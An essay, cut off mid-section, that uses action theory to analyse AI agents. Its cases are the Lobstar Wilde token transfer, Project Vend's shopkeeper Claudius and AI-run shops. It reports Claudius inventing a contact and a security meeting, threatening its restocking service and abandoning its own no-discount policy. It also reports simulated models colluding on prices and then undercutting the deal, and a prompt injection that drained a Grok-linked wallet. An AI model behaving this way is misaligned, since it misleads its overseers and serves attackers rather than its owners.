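Pash blames a crash that morning. An OpenClaw agent keeps its notes and a description of its personality in files, and the software adds the main ones to the prompt at the start of each session. The results of its recent actions may exist only in the current conversation. When a conversation grows too long, the software prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then to summarise the older messages. This time the conversation contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected every request that included it. Summarising also required a request to the model, so it failed, and Pash had to start a new session.

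The agent still had its personality and its notes, but it had never written down that it owned 52 million tokens. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations, and it resumed its habit of giving money to beggars. When treasure David wrote, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only afterwards, saw 52 million tokens, and assumed it had just bought them all.

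ForkLog reports another explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a "raw" number from the trading software and sent 52.439 million. Blockchain software often gives amounts in a token's smallest unit, as a bank might list 300 dollars as 30,000 cents, so it's easy to get the decimal point wrong.

The prices are compatible with Branch's theory. If 52,439 tokens were worth 310 dollars, a thousand times as many were worth 310,000 dollars, which is between the agent's figure and Pash's. But the transfer emptied the wallet of LOBSTAR, so the theory can be right only if the wallet held exactly a thousand times what the agent meant to give, which would be quite a coincidence. If Pash's explanation is right, we would expect the agent to send everything. Pash could also read the agent's logs.

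His explanation only works if the agent was careless, because 300 dollars should have bought roughly 50,000 tokens and it believed it had bought 52 million. Its post about the transfer suggests that it was careless, since it wrote that it had tried to send a beggar four dollars when the man had asked for 4 SOL.

Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Within a day, according to SolanaFloor, the token's total market value reached about 13 million dollars, and people had traded 42 million dollars' worth of it. Trading fees helped bring the agent's wallet to more than 300,000 dollars by the end of the weekend. So Pash had something to gain, but that is the only evidence for a stunt, and the evidence against it comes mostly from Pash. If he arranged the transfer, he made the gift and used the agent to do it. Otherwise, we have to ask what the agent did.

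### Intentional under one description but not another

The agent's name refers to Oscar Wilde. ForkLog connects it with Wilde's story "The Model Millionaire", in which a man gives his last coin to a beggar who is really a rich baron. The man gave the coin intentionally, but he didn't intentionally give it to a baron.

This kind of example is central to the theory of action in Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*. Davidson held that a single action has many true descriptions and may be intentional under some but not others. It is intentional under a description if it was caused by the agent's desire to do something of a certain kind and belief that the action, under that description, was of that kind. Ferrero, in *Intention*, discusses Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch to light up a room and thereby alerts a prowler she doesn't know about. She flipped the switch intentionally,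 because she wanted light and believed that flipping the switch would produce it. She alerted the prowler with the same movement of her finger, but not intentionally.

Davidson counted an event as a person's action as long as they did it intentionally under at least one description. He distinguished three ways of spilling coffee. I may spill it on purpose. I may empty my cup on purpose, believing it contains tea, in which case spilling the coffee is still my action, though not an intentional one. Or you may jiggle my hand, in which case the spilling isn't my action.

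How this applies to the transfer depends on where the decimal error occurred. If the model misread a number, it had a false belief about units, and its error was similar to the one Pash describes. But the model may have asked to send 52,439 tokens, and the program around it may have converted the figure wrongly. In that case, the error occurred after the agent had decided what to send.

| True description of what the agent did | The agent misjudged its balance | The software corrupted the number |
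|---|---|---|
| It sent tokens to treasure David | Intentional | Intentional |
| It sent 52.4 million tokens | Intentional | Unintentional |
| It sent all the LOBSTAR in its wallet | Intentional | Unintentional |
| It gave away a fortune | Unintentional | Unintentional |

A false belief can explain an action as well as a true one. In another of Davidson's examples, a man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. His mistaken belief explains why he boards it. In the same way, the agent's belief that the 52 million tokens were the ones it had bought for 300 dollars explains why it sent them. If the software corrupted the number, nothing the agent believed or wanted explains the 52 million, and we have to look at the code instead.

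Even then, on Davidson's theory, the agent gave the tokens away, because people do whatever their actions cause, just as the woman who flipped the switch alerted the prowler. The transfer would have been like my spilling coffee when you jiggle my hand only if the surrounding program had made a payment without any request from the model.

All this assumes that the agent had beliefs and desires, which is as disputed here as it was for Truth Terminal. If it did, its mistake counts in favour of its agency. Davidson pointed out that nobody can miscalculate without calculating, and that making a mistake means acting with the intention of getting a result that doesn't come. When Dennett's vending machine takes the wrong coin, that is a mistake only by its users' standards. The agent had repeatedly given beggars a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens, so giving away its whole holding was a mistake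 by the standard of its own earlier behaviour too.

### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) described a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his record. If the shopper's own list says "butter", it would be absurd for him to correct the mistake by changing the word to "margarine". His mistake is in what he did, which Anscombe called a mistake in performance, as opposed to a mistake in judgement.

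Philosophers usually say that the two lists differ in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The detective's list should match the basket, and the basket should match the shopper's list. Frost (2012) calls direction of fit hopeless, because thinking about what is the case and thinking about what to do are not mirror images. Frost still keeps Anscombe's distinction between the two kinds of mistake.

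According to Pash's explanation, the agent made a mistake in judgement. It was wrong about where the tokens had come from, and then sent the number it meant to send. If it had known that 52,439 was the right number but typed three extra zeros, it would have made a mistake in performance, like someone who tells herself to press button A and presses button B. If the surrounding software changed a correct figure, the agent made neither mistake, and the error was a malfunction.

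The reset also led the agent to use its old conversations as a guide to what it should do next, although they were a record of what it had done, like the detective's list. It concluded from them that it should buy tokens and send them to beggars, and it didn't notice that the wallet already contained a large holding.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A shopper doesn't look into her basket to find out that she is buying food for dinner. The restarted agent had to read its logs to find out what it had been doing, but this need not mean that it wasn't acting. A man with amnesia may have to learn from his diary that he is writing a novel, but once he has read it and started on the next chapter, he knows what he is doing without observing himself. The agent, too, had formed a plan for this particular gift by the time it sent the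 tokens.

### Causes of the wrong kind

Davidson's definition requires the belief and desire to cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows he could do that by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally. In another example, which Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

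Philosophers call these deviant causal chains, and it's easy to make one up for Lobstar Wilde. Pash says the agent had read Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, a book about the need to squander excess wealth. In the made-up case, the agent decides to squander its tokens. It gets so caught up in planning this that it garbles a tool name, crashes, forgets about the tokens, and then gives them away believing they are worth 300 dollars. Its desire causes it to squander the tokens, as it wanted, but it doesn't do so on purpose.

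David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the course the agent had in mind. This handles the pigs and the imaginary crash, since neither was part of the plan. Davidson thought it couldn't handle the climber, because in that case the causal chain goes wrong between the desire and the movement. Despite this problem, the view that reasons are causes is still the dominant position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But anyone who uses Davidson's theory to classify a transfer has to find a suitable belief and desire in the agent's logs and also know how these led to the payment.

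In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci argues that we should stop trying to repair the causal theory. The climber and the gunman lack control, so we should define action by control rather than by its causes. Di Nucci takes the idea from Harry Frankfurt, who proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it happens. An agent can guide something without doing anything to it. A driver coasting downhill at a good speed may never brake or steer, but she is guiding the car because she is ready and able to intervene.

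Frankfurt also required that the guidance be the agent's own. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen by the right amount, but a mechanism in her body guides this movement, not the person herself.

If Pash's explanation is right, Lobstar Wilde guided the payment until it sent the tokens, which nobody could then recall. It based the amount on the balance it looked up, and if the wallet had shown 40,000 tokens, it would presumably have sent 40,000. It was like a driver with a faulty speedometer, who steers and brakes competently but goes much too fast. If the software corrupted the number, the agent guided the choice of recipient but not the amount. This is true even though the faulty software was part of the system, just as a person doesn't guide the widening of her pupils even though they are part of her. If the program had shown the agent the payment's dollar value and required it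 to confirm, the agent would have guided the amount too.

A practical advantage of this theory is that we can ask whether a system is ready to correct its course without first settling whether it has beliefs. But it is hard to say which corrections are the agent's own and which only happen inside it, like the widening of the pupils. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the existing versions of the theory problematic and prefers Anscombe's approach.

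OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes the transfer as a malfunction in which the agent misinterpreted a plea for money. If Pash is right, the crash was a malfunction, but the transfer was an action and a mistake. The agent understood the plea well enough. Similarly, if a woman forgets after a concussion that she inherited a fortune, and gives away everything in her account because she thinks it holds 300 dollars, her memory is impaired but she still gives the money away herself.

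### When an outsider decides where the money goes

Treasure David told a story that Pash thought was invented, but he asked for only 4 SOL and didn't trick the agent into sending more. In May 2026 an outsider did obtain a large transfer by trickery. It involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, and Bankrbot, a trading program that carries out instructions posted there. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet linked to Grok and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely.

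On 4 May, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), a user got Grok to pass a disguised instruction to Bankrbot, which then sent 3 billion DRB tokens to a wallet the user had specified. The tokens were worth an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 dollars. Bankr later said that about 80 per cent of the money had come back and that the rest was in dispute. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because the attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads as part of its ordinary work. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* attributes the loss to the way the AI interpreted its input rather than to a flaw in the smart contracts.

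People can be used like this too. A bookkeeper who pays a forged invoice serves the forger's purpose, but she also acts for her own reasons, since she wants to pay the firm's debts and believes this is one of them. A caller might instead ask a receptionist to read a sentence over the loudspeaker. The sentence is the code for opening the safe, which a guard then opens. The receptionist reads the sentence intentionally, but none of her beliefs or desires concern the safe. Grok's part in the transfer was closer to the receptionist's.

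All of them are instruments in the sense that what they do serves somebody else's purpose, and the bookkeeper shows that an instrument in this sense can also be an agent. Davidson considers a case in which Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. We wouldn't say that Jones shot Clifford, though we might say that Jones killed him. The shooting is still Smith's action, even though Jones wanted it.

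The less a manipulated system's own goals contribute to the result, the more it is an instrument in the transaction and the less it is an agent. One way to test this is to tell the system about the deception. The bookkeeper would stop the payment if she learned that the invoice was forged, because she was trying to pay real debts. A system that would still send the money, as long as the instruction arrived in the right form, had no aim for the deception to exploit. Whoever supplies the instruction then controls the wallet much as a thief with a copied key would. Developers could test a program like Bankrbot by giving it the same order with clear evidence that its owner hadn't authorised it.

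### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Even if the gift to treasure David was the agent's own action, someone may object that the agent had no choice because it was only running a program. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) answers that a system has free will if it meets three conditions.

1. It is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
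2. It has alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that it could take.
3. It has causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Under List's test for the third condition, a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would also perform it in similar circumstances with it. On Pash's explanation, the agent passes, because it would not have sent 52 million tokens if it had known what they were worth, and it would probably have sent them to any other beggar who had amused it that morning. In the Grok case, the stranger's message made the difference. If the message had specified another recipient, the money would presumably have gone there, whatever Grok was trying to achieve.

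List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we can explain its behaviour best by assuming that it does. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because we can explain it at least as simply as a fixed rule that turns each position into the next. Pash, an engineer who had the logs, explained the crash by a limit of 200 characters, but he explained the transfer by what the agent remembered, saw and assumed. It would be hard to explain the transfer as clearly without mentioning any of these. However, Pash was fond of the agent and called it "he" throughout, so his choice of words is not strong evidence by itself.

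The objection from determinism targets the second condition. If the exact state of a computer fixes what it will do next, it never has more than one possible action. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a thousand different exact states of the computer all fit the description "has read the beggar's post, enjoys mocking beggars, and has money to spend". In 700 of them the agent sends tokens, and in the other 300 it ignores the post. Each exact state has only one outcome, but both outcomes are compatible with the description. List argues that choice belongs at this higher level because we explain what agents do in terms of their beliefs and goals.

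This can look like a trick, since a tossed coin could also land either way if we leave out enough detail. List doesn't have to call the coin free, because a coin has no goals and so fails the first condition. But a critic can still object that the agent has alternatives only because we have ignored the facts that rule them out. The critic would have to say the same about human beings if the exact state of a brain fixes what a person does next. So the reply won't persuade anyone who thinks freedom requires an open future at every level, but it shows that deterministic hardware is no special reason to deny free will to machines.

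Other philosophers think that free will doesn't require alternatives. Frankfurt argued for this in 1969 with examples that we can adapt. Imagine that Pash had secretly installed a script that would have sent treasure David the tokens if the agent had ignored him. The agent sends them for its own reasons, and the script never runs. The tokens would have gone to him in any case, but the agent seems no less free for that. On Davidson's view of such cases, whether the agent sent the tokens intentionally still depended on the agent. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt can't combine this view of free will with his view that acting means being ready to intervene, as with the driver who could have braked. If acting requires that readiness, an agent that acts must be able to do something else.

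Many AI systems also do nothing until someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that we should therefore see their behaviour as a collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List compares such systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. Pash did have to restart Lobstar Wilde after the crash and tell it to carry on, but he didn't tell it to answer treasure David.

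List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think in moral terms. He believes great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack that ability. When Lobstar Wilde sent the tokens, it posted that it would laugh if the uncle died the next day. We would reproach a person for writing that, because a person can understand why it is cruel. We can't tell from the three conditions whether the agent could understand this.

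## An AI shopkeeper told to make a profit

Lobstar Wilde's gift was over in minutes, so it can't show whether an AI system can stick to a plan. Running a shop is a better test, because a shopkeeper who decides on Monday to stop giving discounts has to refuse a customer who asks for one on Thursday. In 2025 Anthropic put one of its models in charge of a small shop for its staff, and has published detailed accounts of what happened.

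### A fridge, some baskets and an instruction to make money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, set up a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A language-model agent nicknamed Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop. According to its prompt, it owned a vending machine, its task was to make profits by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

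Claudius could search the web, change the prices at the checkout, talk to customers on the office Slack, and write notes to itself. It had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but the messages went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling it. People from Andon Labs also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Claudius decided what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder.

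Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted, and it refused orders for dangerous things. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost 15 dollars online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, other people wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a large number and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked it into discount codes, and it gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

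On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

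Claudius then noticed that it was April Fools' Day. It wrote in its notes that, at a meeting, security had told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. No such meeting took place, but Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. The episode left a false event in Claudius's notes, which were its only long-term memory.

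### Bratman on intentions and plans

Ordering stock to sell later is a simple kind of planning, but Dung's high level requires coherent plans over long periods. Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* gives the standard account of such planning.

Davidson had explained intentional action by a desire and a belief. Bratman argued that an intention is a further kind of state with its own role. Suppose a woman would like to spend Saturday with her sister and would also like to spend it at the sea. She can reasonably have both desires. Once she intends to visit her sister, the matter is settled, and on Saturday she will go unless something makes her reconsider. She works out which train to take and turns down a lunch invitation for Saturday that she would otherwise have considered. She can't sensibly intend to go to the sea that day as well, because she knows she can't do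 both.

Bratman's explanation is that people have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with themselves. The sister can buy food for two because she can count on the visit. If the woman reconsidered her options every hour, neither she nor anyone else could count on what she said about Saturday.

Bratman thought she is reasonable in not reconsidering her plan if her general habits of reconsidering serve her well over time, even if they occasionally make her miss something better. Sticking to the plan in such a case may seem irrational, but he didn't think she should stick to it whatever happens. If the trains stop running, she should think again. In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested a version of this idea on simulated agents. Those that stuck to their plans did better when the simulated world changed slowly, and those that often reconsidered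 did better when it changed fast.

### The discount codes that came back

Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. One of them asked whether this was wise when 99 per cent of the shop's customers were Anthropic employees. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.60, a profit of 60 cents. With the discount, the customer pays $1.95 and the shop loses 5 cents. If the shop sells 99 out of 100 drinks at the discount, it loses $4.95 on those and makes 60 cents on the other one, for a total loss of $4.35. It would have made $60 by selling all 100 at full price.

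Claudius answered that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

If a human shopkeeper had formed this intention, it would have changed how she dealt with the next customer. To carry it out, she would have deleted the codes from the checkout. When a colleague asked for 25 per cent off on Thursday, she would have refused without working out whether this particular discount was worth it. This is useful because each discount costs only 65 cents and pleases a customer, so a shopkeeper who considers each request separately could grant all of them and end the month with a loss. She might still change her mind, for instance if sales halved, but then she would be dropping a policy for a reason rather than behaving as though she had never adopted it.

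Anthropic doesn't report what happened between the announcement and the next discount, and several explanations fit. Claudius may have failed to write the decision down or to check its notes, and so lost the policy when the conversation dropped out of its prompt. Or it may have had the policy in its prompt and given in anyway.

Claudius may also never have had the intention. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. The employee who criticised the discount was also making a request, and Claudius may have agreed with him for the same reason it agreed with the next person who wanted a bargain. Anyone with the logs could narrow this down by checking whether the policy was in the prompt when the model offered the next code.

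Claudius planned over hours or days, but it was poor at sticking to its decisions. People who break resolutions are still planners, but the smoker keeps most of her other plans and usually knows that she is breaking this one. Anthropic found that Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes, and nothing in its account suggests that Claudius noticed that its actions contradicted what it had announced.

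### An AI chief executive and a ban on onion futures

Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a healthier business. The shop, which Claudius had named Vendings and Stuff, now had two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

Anthropic had upgraded the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to 4.5. It had also given Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering an item. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a human had to approve every purchase.

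Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a boss called Seymour Cash, a second agent running on the same model. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and the shopkeeper needed its approval for financial decisions. In one message, it banned any price with a margin under 50 per cent. In the same message, it gave the shop's revenue as 2,649.20 dollars, the target as 15,000, and the gap between them as 12,287.25, about 64 dollars too small.

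After Seymour Cash arrived as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. It rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour Cash's management.

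The agents could drop a plan for a good reason. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price differed, one side would pay the other the difference. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. Bratman would count this as sensible reconsideration, because the agent had learned something that made its plan a bad one, whereas nothing similar explained the return of the discount codes.

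### A better agent or better software?

Anthropic made most of these changes during the same few months, and it didn't test them separately.

| Change | What kind of change it was | What Anthropic reports about it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced 3.7 | Model | No separate result |
| Stock list showing what each item had cost | Software | Meant to make sales at a loss less likely |
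| Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request | Instructions | Higher prices and longer waits, but among the most effective changes |
| Seymour Cash became chief executive | A second agent on the same model | Little help, and possibly harmful |
| A third agent, Clothius, took over clothing and other branded goods | Division of labour | Many of its products made a decent profit |
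| Staff got tired of pressing for discounts | Customers | Helped to reduce unwise discounts |

A proper test would also have run the old model with the new software and the new model with the old software. Even then, there might be no single way to divide the improvement between them. Suppose the old combination loses 100 dollars a week and the new one makes 50, an improvement of 150. If the old model with the new software makes 30, changing only the software adds 130. If the new model with the old software makes 10, changing only the model adds 110. These add up to 240 because each change fixes some of the same mistakes. For example, a more capable model checks what a cube cost before selling it, but a less capable one can also avoid selling at a loss if the stock list shows the cost.

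Phase two shows that the whole system got better at running a shop, but not that the model got better at planning. The most specific evidence is for the procedures, which Anthropic compares to the checklists that firms use as a kind of institutional memory. Anthropic added the step of checking prices and prompted Claudius to follow it, so Claudius didn't make that decision itself and then keep to it. Following a firm's checklist is weak evidence that an employee is an excellent planner, though she may be one.

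Simulations are better for comparing models, because every model can run the same business. Andon Labs built one called Vending-Bench before Project Vend. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with daily fees, dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* began like this.

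| Model | Average final balance in dollars |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15,514.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,181.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,936.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,619.37 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9,047.03 |

Keeping a business going for a simulated year takes more persistence than Claudius showed in its first month, and here the differences between scores come mainly from the models. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times what the best of these models made.

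Some broken commitments in these simulations may be deliberate rather than failures of planning. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have lost track of the agreement, or it may have planned all along to undercut rivals that kept to it. A human trader who planned this would be breaking a promise but carrying out her intention.

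### Real shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of real shops, with less success. It wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* that its earlier agents struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and commissioned a mural. By September 2026, Luna had $60,000 left and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run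 Store* (2026).

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in just over 5,700 dollars and had less than 5,000 left from a budget of more than 21,000, though much of the spending was on one-off costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

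A shop can lose money for reasons that have nothing to do with planning, and a good human manager might also fail with ten customers a day. Mona's individual mistakes are better evidence of poor planning. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee told the Associated Press that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of the text it can take in at one time (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona can't make a new order fit with orders it has forgotten, even if each one looks sensible by itself.

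Luna's trouble with an employee is more like the problem with the discount codes. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Andon Labs then asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

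The policy affected Luna's decision as soon as Luna read it, so the problem in this case seems to have been memory. Luna could form and apply a policy but didn't remember it when the worker came in late. Human managers forget their own rules too, which is one reason they put reminders in calendars, and a similar reminder would be easy to add to Luna's software. By Bratman's standard, these shopkeepers can plan, but their plans often fail to govern what they do weeks later unless someone reminds them.

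### Which thing is the shopkeeper?

Whether Claudius went back on a decision depends on what Claudius is. If the copy of Claude that abolished the discount codes and the copy that offered the next one were different agents, then neither went back on its own decision. Similarly, if one shop assistant refuses discounts in the morning and another grants them in the afternoon, neither has changed their mind.

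The shopkeeper could be at least four things: the model (the trained network), one running copy of it (the network processing a single continuous stretch of text), the character called Claudius, or the whole system of model, notes, records and tools. A shopkeeper should pursue a reasonably unified set of aims, last as long as its plans do, and be able to affect the shop.

| Candidate | Unified aims? | Lasts as long as the plans? | Can affect the shop? |
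|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No, because it played both Claudius and Seymour Cash | No, because Anthropic replaced it twice | Only through tools |
| One running copy | Usually | No, because it ends when the text does | Only through tools |
| The named character | Mostly | Yes, while people keep using the name | Only through whatever system plays it |
| The model with its records and tools | Mostly | Yes, if the records carry over | Yes |

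The model is the right thing to examine for some purposes. Claudius and Seymour Cash had many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same model, and retraining it would have changed both. But treating the model as the shopkeeper loses the distinction between Claudius, which asked for permission to give refunds, and Seymour Cash, which sometimes refused.

Customers dealt with the character Claudius, whose name survived every upgrade. Luna's name has apparently survived one too. In August 2026 it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published in December, shows a screen in the shop with the name Luna above "Claude Fable 5.2". Names are easy to reassign, however. During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, employees persuaded Claudius to announce that a colleague named Mihir had been elected to the job, and Anthropic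 had to step in. Renaming Claudius would not have changed the shop's prices, but customers would have been dealing with something new if Anthropic had given the name to a different program with empty records.

That leaves the whole system, which fits the criteria best. An argument Andy Clark and David Chalmers made in 1998 supports counting the records as part of it. They imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as other people would recall it from memory. They concluded that the notebook is part of his mind, because it is always at hand and he relies on it without hesitation. Claudius's notes had much the same role. But the same reasoning excludes records that the system doesn't use. Luna's attendance policy was in its files for months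 while Luna acted as if it had none, so the policy wasn't part of the system during that time.

The best objection is that the books belong to the shop, not to whoever runs it. When a human manager leaves and her successor takes over the accounts, supplier list and sign, we say the shop has a new manager. By the same reasoning, Vendings and Stuff got a new shopkeeper when Sonnet 4.0 replaced Sonnet 3.7.

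The comparison is imperfect, because the old manager takes her memories and plans with her and can use them to run another shop. Everything Sonnet 3.7 had learned about the shop was in the notes, so it took nothing away. Bratman later argued that plans help connect a person's earlier and later selves, because carrying out today what she decided last month links her to that decision. This suggests that there is some basis for speaking of one continuing agent if the new model carries on with the old plans as its own, for example by reading "no discount codes" in the notes and refusing the next request for that reason, but little basis if it ignores the notes.

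It also follows that the shopkeeper's unity comes in degrees, and that Claudius had rather little of it even before Anthropic changed the model. Its decisions rarely lasted until the end of the week, so it was only loosely connected to its own past.

It is also hard to say what counts as part of the system. Fortune (2026) describes a "lead agent" recruiting the barista for the café, so Mona may be several programs working together. A clerk at Andon Market said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Unlike a person, the software can also be copied. If Andon Labs copied Luna's files to a second shop in Oakland, both copies would have a record of commissioning the mural, and after a week they would have different stock and plans. There would then seem to be two agents with a shared past, in which case neither would have a better claim to be the original Luna.

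### Why ownership, blame and incentives need an answer

Legally, none of the four candidates owns the shop's money, and Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the staff. But anyone who sets money aside for an AI agent has to specify which system may spend it. If the 60,000 dollars is for Luna to use and there are now two Lunas, someone must decide whether each gets half or both can draw on the same account. If they share the account, either could spend money the other had planned to use.

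Blame raises a similar problem. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that if the store fails, "it's my failure, not a team of engineers pulling levers". If the model has changed since then, Claude Fable 5.2 may now be apologising for stock that an earlier model chose. That would be reasonable if Luna is the whole system, but strange if Luna is the model. The post also plays down the role of the engineers, who chose the model, wrote its instructions and reminded it of its own attendance policy.

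Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, separate two tasks for the law. One is to trace each AI action to a human who can answer for it, which they call thin identity. They imagine a man who lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI visits him because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within his instructions. Investigators must work out which program did what before they can determine which person should have prevented this.

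The other task, thick identity, means finding units that last and have coherent goals of their own. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need this because people can't supervise everything their agents do, so it will sometimes have to give the agents themselves a reason to behave. A penalty can do that only if it falls on the system whose goals led to the harm. They propose a kind of registered company that AI agents would run. The company's property would give them a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals.

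Suppose a city fined Luna's shop 1,000 dollars for misleading price labels. The fine could affect the whole system only if the loss was recorded and later copies read the records and changed the labels because of it. It would not affect the network, which runs in many other places, or a copy that had already finished its work. Arbel and colleagues expect competent agents to respond to penalties like this. Claudius had a similar reason to stop giving discounts, because its balance was falling, but it kept giving them.

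## An AI program that must earn money to keep running

Andon Labs' shops could lose money for months and stay open, because the company kept paying for the AI that ran them. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, software for an AI agent that has to pay for its own computing and stops when it can't. Such an agent seems to have needs, and some philosophers think that only a thing with its own needs can have its own purposes, or act at all.

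### How Automaton pays its way

Conway Research's *Automaton* describes the project's own software as "the first AI that can earn its own existence". A person installs the software, names the agent and writes its first instruction. The software then creates a cryptocurrency wallet and starts running a language model in a loop. Each prompt includes the amount of money the agent has left. The agent can rent servers, register web addresses and buy access to language models. It pays in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that their issuers aim to keep worth a dollar each. A timer keeps checking the balance while the loop is paused.

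The agent's balance determines which of four modes it is in. In the normal mode it uses an expensive model. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, checks in less often and drops tasks that can wait. In the critical mode it does as little as possible apart from looking for income. When the balance reaches zero it stops, which Conway Research describes as "physics" rather than punishment.

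Suppose an agent has 12 dollars and earns nothing. With invented costs and thresholds, its last days would go like this.

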